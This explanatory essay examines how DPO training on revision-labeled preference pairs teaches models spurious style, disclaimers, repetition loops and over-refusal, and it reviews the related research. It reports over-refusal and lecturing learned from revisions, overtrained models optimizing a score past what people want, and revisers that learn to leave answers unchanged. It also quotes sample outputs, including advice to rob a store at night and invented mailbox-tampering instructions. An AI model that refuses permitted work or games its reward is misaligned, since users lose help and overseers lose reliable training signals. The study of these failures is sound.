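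*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) analyzes this process for simple models in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines an answer's log-probability. For these models, DPO is exactly a logistic regression on the feature differences between the chosen and rejected answers. At the start of training the gradient is $-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\mu$, where $\mu$ is the average feature difference, so from the first step the model begins to use any feature whose average difference isn't zero. In the toy example $\mu = (1, 0.4)$, which gives the same ratio of 2.5.

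To find where training ends up, Moya and colleagues approximate the loss for small reward differences and get

$$\Sigma\,\tilde\theta = \tfrac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the change in the feature weights and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of average products of feature differences. For the toy example, the solution is $\tilde\theta = (2/\beta,\ 0)$, so quality gets no weight. The style difference and the label are both always one, so style alone fits the data perfectly. But the approximation only holds when reward differences are far below one, and here the difference is two, so the exact loss, which gives 0.42 for quality, is more reliable.

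Moya and colleagues also found the effect in a real language model. According to *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a blog post about the work, they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct information about two hotels and had it choose one for a user. In the training data, relevant features such as the hotels' ratings were correlated with irrelevant ones such as their street numbers. Tests on data where the correlation was missing or reversed showed that the model had learned to rely on the irrelevant features too.

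The toy example exaggerates the problem in some ways. It gives every revision the same amount of extra style. If a few revisions read more like drafts than their own drafts did, the style weight would settle at a finite value. Real training also stops after an epoch or two. Finally, the toy example treats style as worthless, although clearer organization is a matter of style and helps readers.

If the revisions are good answers, learning to write like them may do no harm. But with $\beta$ below 1, DPO exaggerates their style. An opening phrase is either present or absent, so the exaggeration stops once every answer has it. Length and flourishes can keep growing, because a linear reward that rises with one extra paragraph rises further with a second.

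In another respect, the toy example understates the problem because it has only one style feature. A language model can combine many weak hints, none of which is enough to identify a revision by itself.

### Traces of the revising conversation

The most obvious hints that a response is a revision are phrases left over from the conversation in which it was written. Hugging Face found revisions that began with "sure, here is a revised response" or "based on the messages above", which make sense as replies to a rewrite request but not to a user who asked one question and never saw a draft. Drafts wouldn't normally contain these phrases, so even if they are rare, they always count in favor of the revision. Hugging Face reports that small models in particular need worked examples, a good system prompt or some cleaning of the output to avoid them.

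Worked examples introduce their own style. In one Hugging Face example, a user asks for ideas to prank a boss, and the draft lists ten pranks. The revision instruction is to remove all harmful content and politely point out the user's harmful assumptions. The example revision is two sentences long and contains no pranks, not even kind ones. It acknowledges that the user wants prank ideas, then says "it's important to consider the potential harm" and lists what could go wrong.

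Commentary on the user's assumptions is part of what this particular instruction asks for, so here it isn't a revision artifact. Another principle in the same constitution only asks the model to make the response more suitable for children. But the worked examples are there to show the model what a revision looks like, and the polite warning probably spreads to revisions under principles that never asked for it. It is an artifact in those pairs, and the label rewards it just the same. (Refusal can spread as a style in the same way.)

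Hugging Face also used the effect on purpose. To imitate xAI's chatbot Grok, the team rewrote two principles for a second dataset so that revisions would be sarcastic or humorous. In the worked example, a user complains about poor people on welfare. The draft is already courteous and balanced. The revision makes much the same point about the complexity of poverty, but begins "Oh honey, are you under a lot of stress?" A preference pair made from these two answers would teach a model almost nothing but tone, which is what the developers wanted.

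Some of the generated answers have the tone but little else. One user asked whether it's better to rob a convenience store in the morning or at night. The answer, written in the voice of a cowboy, insulted the user's intelligence, recommended the night because fewer people are around, and then warned about getting caught. The reply to "Hispanic Word of the Day", an apparently harmless request, was a sneer at the user that didn't include a word of the day.

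### One corrected count and several flourishes

A reviser that follows its instructions well can also add things the draft didn't need. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) instructed GPT-4-turbo to make answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct clearer, more correct and more engaging, and always labeled the revision as preferred.

In their published example, a user supplies a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, and asks how relevant "A restaurant in Paris" is as an example. The draft contradicts itself, counting two Paris restaurants in one place and three in another. These are the main changes:

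| Draft | Revision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "only 2 out of 5 restaurants" | "3 out of the 5 restaurants" | Corrects the count |
| Names the three restaurants once, under "Frequency" | Names them under "Specificity" instead | Moves a detail |
| No comment on what the specificity means | "highlights Paris's prominence in the dataset" | Adds commentary |
| Calls the share of Paris restaurants significant | Adds that it "underscores the city's significance" and suggests "a major focus" | Says the same thing at greater length |
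| "a strong match" | Adds "Paris's iconic status as a culinary capital" | Adds praise that the table doesn't support |
| Ends by asking the user to rate the example | Ends with "making our example notably pertinent" | Replaces a question with a flourish |

Both answers conclude that the example is "Highly Relevant". The revision is rightly labeled as preferred because it fixes a factual error. But the label applies to the whole answer, and the pair doesn't indicate which of the six changes justified it. Across a dataset, training gives the most weight to the changes that recur most consistently. Flourishes can recur more often than corrected miscounts, because a reviser can add a flourish to any answer but can correct a miscount only if the draft contains one.

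D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed their method to limit this problem by keeping revisions small. They measured the overlap between the two answers in a pair by dividing the number of tokens that appear in both by the number that appear in either. The overlap was 43% for their revisions, compared with 24% when GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer instead of revising one. Two answers sampled from Llama and ranked by a judge overlapped by 39%, nearly as much as the revisions.

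Overlap measures how much two answers differ, but the toy reward depends on how regularly they differ in the same direction. Two samples from one model may differ by a flourish, and either of them may be the one that has it. In a revision-labeled pair, the flourish is usually in the chosen answer. A smaller difference does slow the growth of the style weight, so in a short training run minimal revisions should help. (The models that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained on these pairs did improve.)

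### Better answers without a draft

The usual account of revision is that the model finds a fault in its draft and fixes it. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Alignment of LLM using Inference-Free Self-Refinement*, showed that part of the improvement needs no draft. They used one fixed instruction, "Please generate a better response", with no critique. In one condition it followed the question and the model's first answer. In another it followed the question alone, so there was nothing for the new response to be better than. The table gives the win rates of the resulting answers against the model's ordinary ones, where 50% would mean no improvement:

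| Model | Instruction without a draft | Instruction after a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 66.7% | 77.1% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 70.6% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.2% | 95.2% |

For every model, more than half of the gain over 50% appeared even without a draft. When measured by a separate reward model's scores, about two fifths of the gain did.

The paper's opening example suggests that some of the gain comes from style rather than correctness. The model is given the riddle "What runs around the whole yard without moving?" and first answers "A fence," which is correct. After the instruction, it takes three sentences to give the same answer, adding that a fence encloses the yard and that a continuous structure can be thought of as running around it.

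A draft and its revision therefore differ partly because the model was asked for something better only when it wrote the revision. That difference would exist even if the draft had no faults. Ning and colleagues found that a second model often did about as well without seeing the draft, which supports this, but their second model was also more capable. Ma and colleagues used the same model throughout, so the request itself must account for the change.

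On a favorable reading, a model trained on such pairs learns to answer the first time as though someone had asked for its best effort, which users might well want. But the evidence that revised answers are better comes from graders with their own preferences. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that longer responses tend to receive higher ratings and that their measures may not fully match what people prefer.

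They also looked at what their models would write after "A fence". Given only the riddle, a Llama3-8B model trained with DPO gave a full stop 80% of the probability. Adding the instruction to improve an answer, without a draft, lowered this to 50%. Given both an earlier answer and the instruction, the most likely continuations were "may", "surrounds" and "might", with "may" and "might" together getting 38%. After further training on existing judged pairs arranged in this format, the combined share of those two words rose to 56%. This is a single riddle, but it shows that a request for improvement can produce hedges where the plain answer had none.

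The wording of the request matters as well. On Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, the DPO-trained model's ordinary answers had an average reward score of 1.21. Second answers scored 1.34 when the instruction asked for a "better" response, 1.23 when it asked for "another" and 1.09 when it asked for a "worse" one. Rewriting barely changed the score unless the instruction asked for a better or worse answer. A constitutional principle is much more specific than these instructions, so revisions based on it probably take on whatever the model associates with sounding harmless.

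Revisions can be longer or shorter than the original answers. The fence answer grew from two words to a paragraph, while the prank answer shrank from a list of ten items to two sentences. A model can learn a preference for one length over the other if most revisions in the dataset change length in the same direction. A dataset of harmful requests, for example, could easily teach brevity.

### Boilerplate from judged pairs

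Stock phrases in a trained model can have causes other than the automatic label. Bai and colleagues saw many of them after training on judged pairs. When trained too long, their reinforcement-learning models became overly harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, or added reassurance to most answers. When asked whether terrorist attacks can be justified, one model condemned them at length and then told the user, "You are valid, valued, and cared for."

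The phrases might have started in the earlier fine-tuning on revisions, but Bai and colleagues attribute them to overtraining, in which a model keeps raising its score after the score has stopped measuring what people want. A preference model that slightly favors warmth is enough to cause this, because reinforcement learning keeps adding warmth as long as that raises the score.

In trying to fix the problem, the team found that labels reflecting how sure the feedback model was gave much better results than labels of 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, and models trained on them gave more extreme answers. The team got the best results by limiting those probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Always labeling the revision as preferred amounts to a label of 100% on every pair. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward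 lead of 0.41 matches a label of 60%, but no finite lead matches a label of 100%.

Judges also reward length. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of medical answers, the winners of pairwise comparisons were systematically longer than the losers, even where they were no better on the measures most important for safety. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj et al., 2026) likewise concludes that preference models may rely too much on superficial cues.

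Calling this a bias assumes that the extra length is useless, which is hard to establish. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers had models write answers of different intended quality, and the better ones tended to be longer. They then generated new answers to reverse which one in each pair was longer, and had the same human annotators judge again. They still could not separate length from substance, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis and rewriting to a word count can change quality in other ways. The same difficulty applies to revisions, where some of what looks like padding may be explanation that a reader needed.

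### The same answers under two labels

Labeling the same pairs once by origin and once by comparison isolates the effect of the label. Huang and Goyal (2025) did this in *DCRM*. For each of 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, they took one answer from Gemma-2-9B-IT and one from the weaker Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. They labeled the pairs once by letting a reward model pick the winner and once by always choosing Gemma's answer. The reward model chose Gemma's answer about 70% of the time, the same figure as in the toy example.

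They trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on each version with DPO at $\beta = 0.1$. All scores are better when higher:

| Test | Before training | Reward model picks winner | Gemma always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 12.6 | 14.1 | 13.3 |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 10.4 | 11.5 | 9.0 |
| MT-Bench | 5.41 | 5.52 | 5.24 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 8.9 | 10.6 | 6.7 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 23.3 | 22.2 | 18.6 |
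| MixEval-Hard (mixed hard questions) | 24.6 | 25.7 | 20.6 |

Always labeling the revised answer as the preferred one made the model do worse than before training on every test except the length-adjusted one. Its answers on AlpacaEval also became 22% shorter.

Huang and Goyal counted which tokens became more frequent in the model's answers after training. Five of the top ten were parts of emojis, and most of the others were symbols for bold text and bullet points. The same kinds of tokens were much more common in Gemma's answers than in Mistral's. They also had GPT-4o-mini name the three most prominent differences between the answers before and after training. With the reward model's labels, 29% of these differences were improvements in something relevant, such as correctness or helpfulness, compared with 19% with fixed labels. The gap was much smaller in the training pairs themselves, at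 40% compared with 36%.

When the reward model prefers Mistral's answer, it corrects a label that was probably wrong, but it also means that the preferred answer is no longer always in Gemma's style. The benchmark scores don't separate these two effects, though the emojis are hard to explain by wrong labels alone. The style gap between two model families is probably wider than the gap between a draft and a revision by the same model.

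Huang and Goyal saw something similar with the self-play recipe, which always labels a human's answer as preferred over the model's own. After training, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 23.9% to 18.2%. The human solutions contained more digits than the model's, and the trained model also wrote more digits, in repetitive sentences full of meaningless calculations.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that such shortcuts can make models less safe. They trained six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on pairs of answers to 10,000 safety-related prompts. When GPT-4o's answer was always preferred to the model's own, the loss dropped to almost zero within a few steps, as the toy model predicts when a feature perfectly identifies the preferred answer. A simple linear classifier could tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones almost without error. After this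 training, 30% to 66% of jailbreak attempts succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 1% to 29% when both answers came from the model itself and a reward model ranked them. Scores on general benchmarks hardly differed between the two setups.

This comparison changes both the source of the answers and the method of labeling, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. Wang and colleagues tried to identify the shortcut the models had learned, using pairs in which a human-chosen answer from the dataset always beat the model's own. When they matched the average length of chosen and rejected answers, the attack success rate went from 51% to 49%. Stripping out formatting raised it to 60%, and when they matched relevance to the prompt, it was 53%. None of these features alone explained what the models had learned. A developer who removes "here is a revised response" and evens out the lengths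 may still have data in which revisions are easy to recognize.

Models don't always come to rely on shortcuts, however. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) varied how often an irrelevant feature accompanied the right answer, from 10% to 90% of the training examples. The higher rate often made models worse, but in mathematical reasoning DPO held up relatively well, as did KTO, a related method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. Even at 90%, though, one example in ten contradicts the shortcut, while a feature that appears in every revision and in no draft has no exceptions.

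## Degenerate edits and what training does with them

A revision that differs from its draft only in style can still be a good answer. A degenerate edit either changes the text without serving the principle or damages the text. The invented examples below show five kinds of degenerate edit. In all but the deletion example, the user wants to open a neighbor's mailbox.

| Kind | Draft | Revision | What the automatic label rewards |
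|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | "Slide a thin piece of metal behind the latch." | "Slide a thin strip of metal behind the latch." | The word "strip" |
| Paraphrase | "Slide a thin piece of metal behind the latch." | "Work some flat metal in behind the latch." | Other words for the same instruction |
| Appended disclaimer | "Slide a thin piece of metal behind the latch." | "Slide a thin piece of metal behind the latch. Please note that this may be illegal." | Instructions that come with a warning |
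| Deletion of useful content | "Your landlord can replace the broken key to your mailbox." | "Tampering with a mailbox is a crime." | Withholding help |
| Repeated or broken text | "Slide a thin piece of metal behind the latch." | "I can't help with that. Have a great day! :) Have a great day! :) Have a" | The loop along with the refusal |

All five are automatically labeled as preferred because the revision came second. Some are common, as shown by the mostly unchanged answers in Chen and colleagues' tests and the warnings Llama 3.1 added.

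A revision that exactly copies the original answer does no harm, because DPO subtracts the rejected text's gradient from the chosen text's and the two are identical. If even one word differs, the gradients no longer cancel, and DPO trains the model to favor the revised wording even when it is no better.

### How DPO treats nearly identical answers

A language model gives each token of an answer a probability based on the text before it, and the log-probability of the whole answer is the sum over its tokens. Suppose the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ first differ at position $t_0$. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, show that the DPO gradient then reduces to

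$$\nabla\mathcal{L} = -\beta c\Big[\sum_{t\ge t_0}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}) - \sum_{t\ge t_0}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_{l,t}\mid x,y_{l,<t})\Big]$$

where $c$ is the pair's weight. Everything before $t_0$ drops out. The two answers have the same tokens there after the same text, so the push up for one and the push down for the other cancel exactly.

When a revision only appends a disclaimer to a harmful draft, both answers begin with the entire draft, so the harmful instructions cancel in the DPO loss. The answers differ only after that point, where the chosen one has a warning and the rejected one has an end-of-answer token. DPO therefore trains the model to add a warning after the instructions, and the pair contains no direct signal against giving the instructions.

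When a word changes in the middle, the text after it doesn't cancel exactly, because the same words now follow slightly different openings. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, worked out what happens to the chosen answer in one training step:

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big)$$

Here $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, and $C$ is a positive constant. Similar answers tend to have similar gradients, which makes the inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ large. If it exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$, the chosen answer becomes less likely. The loss still falls because it depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, and the rejected answer's log-probability drops even more.

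For two answers that differ in one word, Yuan and colleagues break this down by position. Words before the change stay as they were, the changed word becomes more likely in the chosen answer, and the shared words after it become less likely. A simplified version of their model, with only two possible words at each position, shows how the later words can outweigh the changed one. If a shared word has probability $p$ after the revision's wording and $q$ after the draft's, its log-probability in the chosen answer changes by

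$$2(1-p)(q-p)$$

in units where the changed word gains 1 (assuming that its two variants started out equally likely). With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$, each shared word loses 0.02. Fifty such words cancel the gain, and with a longer ending the chosen answer loses probability overall.

Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. Training made the correct answer more likely when the two answers were just "Positive." and "Negative." It made the correct answer less likely when both answers continued with "sentiment", and even less likely when both continued with "sentiment based on my judgement".

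The prediction assumes that $p$ is at least as large as $q$, meaning that the shared words fit the chosen wording at least as well as the rejected wording. This is reasonable when the changed word corrects an error. It may not hold for a near-copy revision, because the model wrote the shared ending as a continuation of the draft, and on average a model assigns its own text the highest probability in the context where it wrote it. With $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.9$, each shared word gains 0.04, so the ending becomes more likely. If the draft was harmful, training would then make the harmful text in both answers more likely.

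The assumption comes from Pal and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that DPO lowered the probability of chosen answers on datasets where the two answers were a small edit distance apart, meaning that few changes were needed to turn one into the other. According to Yuan and colleagues, Pal's group also proposed a remedy, DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty whenever the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model.

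### When the lost probability goes to the opposite answer

If both answers become less likely, other answers must become more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen answer's probability during such training. They consider it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse.

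Each run of their simplest experiment used a single prompt, in which the model had to agree or disagree with a statement in one token. They first fine-tuned the model on the chosen token and then ran DPO. With "No" chosen over "Never", OLMo-1B's probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. With "Sure" chosen over "Yes", Llama-3-8B's probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "No" and "Never" gained.

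The explanation lies in how a model represents words. Each token has a vector, and training on "No" over "Never" moves the model along the difference between their vectors. The negative meaning that the two words share largely cancels. The tokens that gain are those whose vectors point along whatever is left, and these can include "Yes". (Yuan and colleagues' analysis predicts that a chosen one-token answer always gains, but it holds the model's internal representation of the prompt fixed, whereas Razin and colleagues' analysis lets that change too.)

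For longer answers, they derived a similarity score from the model's hidden embeddings, the internal vectors it computes at each position:

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle h_w, h_l\rangle - \|h_w\|^2$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and the rejected answer. This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition with the sign reversed, so a high score predicts that the chosen answer will lose probability. Razin and colleagues trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores, drawn from UltraFeedback. The higher the scores in a set, the more probability its chosen answers lost, and in sets with low scores they gained.

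Edit distance did not predict the losses in the same test, which seems to contradict Pal and colleagues. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that studies attributing the problem to similar answers have measured similarity in different ways. The data may also matter, because UltraFeedback pairs are separate answers to a prompt, and probably few of them differ by only a word or two. The test therefore provides little evidence about near-copies.

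#### Training on two refusals

In the experiment closest to constitutional training, Razin and colleagues tried to make models refuse more often. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT answer each unsafe prompt twice, using prompts from SORRY-Bench, a refusal test. A judge model classified the answers as refusals or non-refusals, and a refusal was always preferred to a non-refusal. If both answers were the same type, a reward model chose the preferred one. None of the answers were revisions.

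Both models were already fairly cautious, so in more than 70% of the pairs the chosen and rejected answers were both refusals. After DPO, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. Training took probability away from refusals and moved some of it to answers that complied.

Breaking ties between two refusals at random gave similar results, so better labels for these pairs would probably not have prevented the damage. A revision-labeled dataset can easily contain the same kind of pair. If the model already refuses a request, its draft and the revision are both refusals, though the revision may open more politely. The developer means to reinforce refusal but supplies a contrast between two versions of it. Training only on pairs of non-refusals also lowered refusal rates.

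Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop. Adding a fine-tuning term that directly rewards the chosen answer also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more. Razin and colleagues add that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement may often be benign in that setting.

### What has followed, and the remedy in Bielik

Later work has confirmed that the effect is common and persistent. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both the chosen and the rejected answer losing probability in Pythia-410M on ordinary pairs from Anthropic's preference data. In the experiments in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three. With a modified loss that holds an answer closer to the reference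 model as its probability falls, the figure was 4.21%.

Most remedies either protect the chosen answer or concentrate training on the words that differ. The Polish language model Bielik uses the first approach. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2025), in *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report*, adopted DPO-Positive because ordinary DPO can make chosen answers less likely, especially when the two answers barely differ. With $\rho(y)$ again comparing the model in training with the reference model, the loss is

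$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w) - \beta\log\rho(y_l) - \lambda\max(0,\,-\log\rho(y_w))\big)\big]$$

The last term is zero while the chosen answer is at least as likely as it was under the reference model, and grows as the answer's likelihood falls below that level. The team set $\beta = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 2.5$ and trained on about 72,000 pairs.

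Ociepa and colleagues also had large models score every answer from 0 to 10, and dropped pairs whose scores were less than two points apart. When the rejected answer had the higher score, they swapped the labels. Annotators then reviewed the whole dataset by hand. This filtering would have removed most near-copies before training. The team tried several training methods before settling on DPO-Positive, but did not publish a comparison that separates its effect from that of the filtering.

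The filtering would matter even more for revision-labeled pairs. DPO-Positive protects whichever answer carries the chosen label, so with unfiltered revisions it would protect a looping or emptied answer as firmly as a good one. (The anchored objectives that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues developed for revisions also control the chosen answer's probability directly.)

In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), adding a fine-tuning term for the chosen answer to the DPO loss largely kept that answer from becoming less likely, but the model still lost ability on tasks outside the training target.

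The second approach suits small edits better in principle, because it works on the words that differ. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) builds pairs by repeatedly debugging programs, with the corrected version as chosen and the previous version as rejected. These pairs resemble revision-labeled pairs, except that the chosen program must be correct. Since most of the code is the same in both versions, the method leaves the rejected program's shared tokens out of the loss. *TD-DPO* (2026), on dialogue for autism intervention, also builds pairs that differ in a few key tokens and gives those tokens their own weight.

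Fodeh and colleagues combined the two approaches for extracting structured records from text, where a right and a wrong record may differ by one label. Their loss adds direct support for low-probability tokens in the chosen record, including tokens shared by both records, whose contributions cancel out in plain DPO. When they lowered the confidence threshold for receiving this support from 0.87 to 0.25, so that fewer tokens qualified, average accuracy (F1 score) on patient messages fell by 18 points.

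*GAW-PO* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate penalty for each token of the rejected answer. It compares the token's gradient with the gradients of chosen answers and reduces the penalty where they point the same way, because making that token less likely would also weaken the chosen behavior. Trained on about 209,000 pairs, OLMo 3 7B averaged 42.0 over 11 benchmarks with this method and 41.0 with ordinary DPO.

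The difference grew at lower $\beta$, which lets the model move further from its reference. At $\beta = 0.002$, ordinary DPO lost almost all of its performance, while the weighted version reached 47.8. Random weights with the same average did worse than the gradient-based ones, so a weaker penalty alone doesn't explain the gain. But the method takes the chosen label as given. If the revision is degenerate, the method directs the penalty more precisely at the parts of the draft that conflict with that revision.

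### Emojis that turned into a loop

Degenerate edits can also do damage without entering a preference pair. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) ran a version of Constitutional AI on an instruction-tuned Llama 3-8B. Zhang fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 revisions of its own answers to harmful prompts from Anthropic's data.

The second stage used judged pairs, as Anthropic's did, with GPT-4o as the judge. Zhang discarded the 3% of pairs in which GPT-4o expressed no clear preference and ran DPO on about 5,000 others. The whole process changed the model as follows:

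| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench helpfulness, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |

The final model was safer, but it sometimes ended answers with lines such as "Please let me know if you have any further questions" and "Have a great day! :)" and then kept repeating them.

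Zhang traced this to fine-tuning the model to imitate revisions, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis. The model seems to have learned repetition in general from them, since it went on to repeat whole sentences. This fine-tuning came before the preference stage, where GPT-4o judged every pair, so the automatic label can't be the cause.

GPT-4o's judgments did not remove the looping farewell. This may be because the principle in Zhang's published example covers toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias, but not looping farewells. Both answers in a pair also came from the same fine-tuned model, so both could have had the fault. Always labeling the revision as preferred could easily have made the outcome worse, because drafts without the emojis would have been the rejected answers and DPO would have rewarded the emojis directly.

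DPO may have amplified the repetition even with judged pairs. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a squeezing effect, in which pushing down rejected answers can make both answers less likely, and links it to models repeating themselves more. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* summarizes the mechanism as probability concentrating on the token that is already most likely at each position. Once a model has begun to repeat a farewell, it probably assigns a high probability to the next repetition. Zhang describes the loops only in the final model, so how much each stage contributed is unknown.

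### Cleaning the text at both stages

Zhang had suggested having a stronger model clean the revisions, and did so in a follow-up project at Stanford, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. Zhang used GPT-4o-mini to cut repeated sentences and sign-offs to a single copy, remove emojis and stray non-English characters, and delete a final sentence that broke off halfway. The model had to preserve the meaning and return clean text unchanged, and it could not change how far an answer complied with the request.

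The cleaning was applied first to the revisions used for fine-tuning, and then to both answers in every preference pair before GPT-4o judged them, in case the fine-tuned model still produced some repetition. It covered about 22,000 responses in all. Cleaning both answers is important because if a developer with revision-labeled pairs cleaned only the revisions, the cleaning itself would create a difference that predicts the label.

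DPO then ran for one epoch on 9,844 judged pairs with $\beta = 0.1$. Between the first logged step and the end of training, the measurements changed as follows:

| Measure during DPO | Step 10 | Step 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward of chosen answers | 0.033 | 0.469 |
| Implicit reward of rejected answers | 0.014 | 0.093 |
| Gap between them | 0.020 | 0.377 |
| Pairs ranked in the same order as GPT-4o's choice | 31.6% | 67.6% |

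At this $\beta$, an implicit reward of 0.469 means that the trained model gave the chosen answers a log-probability about 4.7 higher, on average, than the reference model did, so likelihood displacement did not occur on average in this run. The model's entropy, a measure of how varied its next-token predictions are, fell only from 1.199 to 1.136, which Zhang takes as a sign that the model had not collapsed.

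These results show that training ran smoothly, but not that cleaning prevented the loops. Zhang prepared tests for repetition, helpfulness and attack success but had not run them on the new models. Zhang also did no matching run on uncleaned text, and the new DPO stage used nearly twice as many pairs as the original. Training curves are weak evidence because, as Zhang notes, the new ones match the healthy part of the original run's curves, and the original model still ended up looping.

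Cleaning is still a sensible precaution, because a model shouldn't learn to imitate strings of emojis. But cleaning can't fix an edit whose content is bad. Zhang's rules would not change a near-copy of a harmful draft or a revision that deletes the useful part of an answer.

### Models that learn to change almost nothing

Near-copies can also result from training a model to revise. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, wanted Gemini models to correct their own answers without outside help. They collected pairs of attempts at math problems from Gemini 1.5 Flash and checked the answers against known solutions. Then they fine-tuned the model on different selections of this data. The table also includes SCoRe, their own reinforcement-learning method:

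| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong turned right | Right turned wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Only successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of two right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

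Training on wrong answers paired with right ones helped mainly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. It corrected hardly more wrong answers than before. The researchers then added pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The model then left answers alone too often, and its second attempts stopped making any difference. Kumar and colleagues compared the texts of the two attempts and found that the fine-tuned models often made no edits at all.

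Ordinary reinforcement learning led to the same habit, even though it rewarded only the second attempt. A model can earn that reward by finding and fixing mistakes, or by giving its best answer first and then repeating it. Both strategies work equally well on the training problems, and repetition seems easier to learn.

SCoRe makes repetition less attractive. In its first stage, the model learns to improve its second attempt while a penalty keeps its first attempt close to the original model's. In the second stage, both attempts earn rewards, and the second also receives a bonus of

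$$\alpha\,\big(r(y_2) - r(y_1)\big)$$

where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The bonus is zero if the revision leaves correctness unchanged and negative if it spoils a right answer. Always labeling the revision as preferred gives full credit in both cases. Without the first stage, the gain from revising shrank from 4.4 points to 2.2, and without the bonus it shrank to 2.6.

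None of these experiments trained on preference pairs, so they show how a reviser can become passive, not what the automatic label does. But if a developer trains a model on its revisions and then has it revise the next batch of drafts, the new revisions could be mostly near-copies, and the automatic label would still mark each one as better than its draft.

Small models may barely change their first answers even before they are trained to revise. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) found that when Qwen2.5-1.5B's second answer to a programming problem was wrong, it had made almost no change to its first answer in 93% of cases, compared with 32% for Gemini. Applying SCoRe's first stage to the small model made training collapse, with the reward falling to zero. Training did not collapse when Qwen had first undergone supervised fine-tuning, which supports the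 paper's explanation that the original model had too little ability to correct itself for the method to build on.

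## Why revision-labeled pairs can teach over-refusal

Constitutional revision can easily delete the useful part of an answer, because an answer that offers no help rarely breaks a rule against harm. A model trained to prefer such revisions may start to refuse safe requests or lecture the people who make them, which researchers call over-refusal.

### From a provocative prompt to a warning

The problem starts with the prompts. Hugging Face used only prompts that crowdworkers had written to bait a model into harmful answers. Many ask for something dangerous, but others only sound improper. A good assistant would answer, for example, a request for cuss words in English and the "Hispanic Word of the Day" request, which got a sneering reply in the sarcastic dataset.

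Most of Anthropic's 16 revision instructions tell the model to remove or avoid something, such as illegal advice or gender bias, but none tells it to keep answering the question. Two also tell it to address the user's harmful assumptions.

Anthropic's 16 principles for comparing two answers are more balanced. Three of them mention helpfulness, and three warn against answers that are preachy, condescending or overly reactive. Bai and colleagues added such warnings because they seemed to improve the models' behavior. A developer who always labels the revision as preferred never uses the comparison principles, so these warnings have no effect on the labels.

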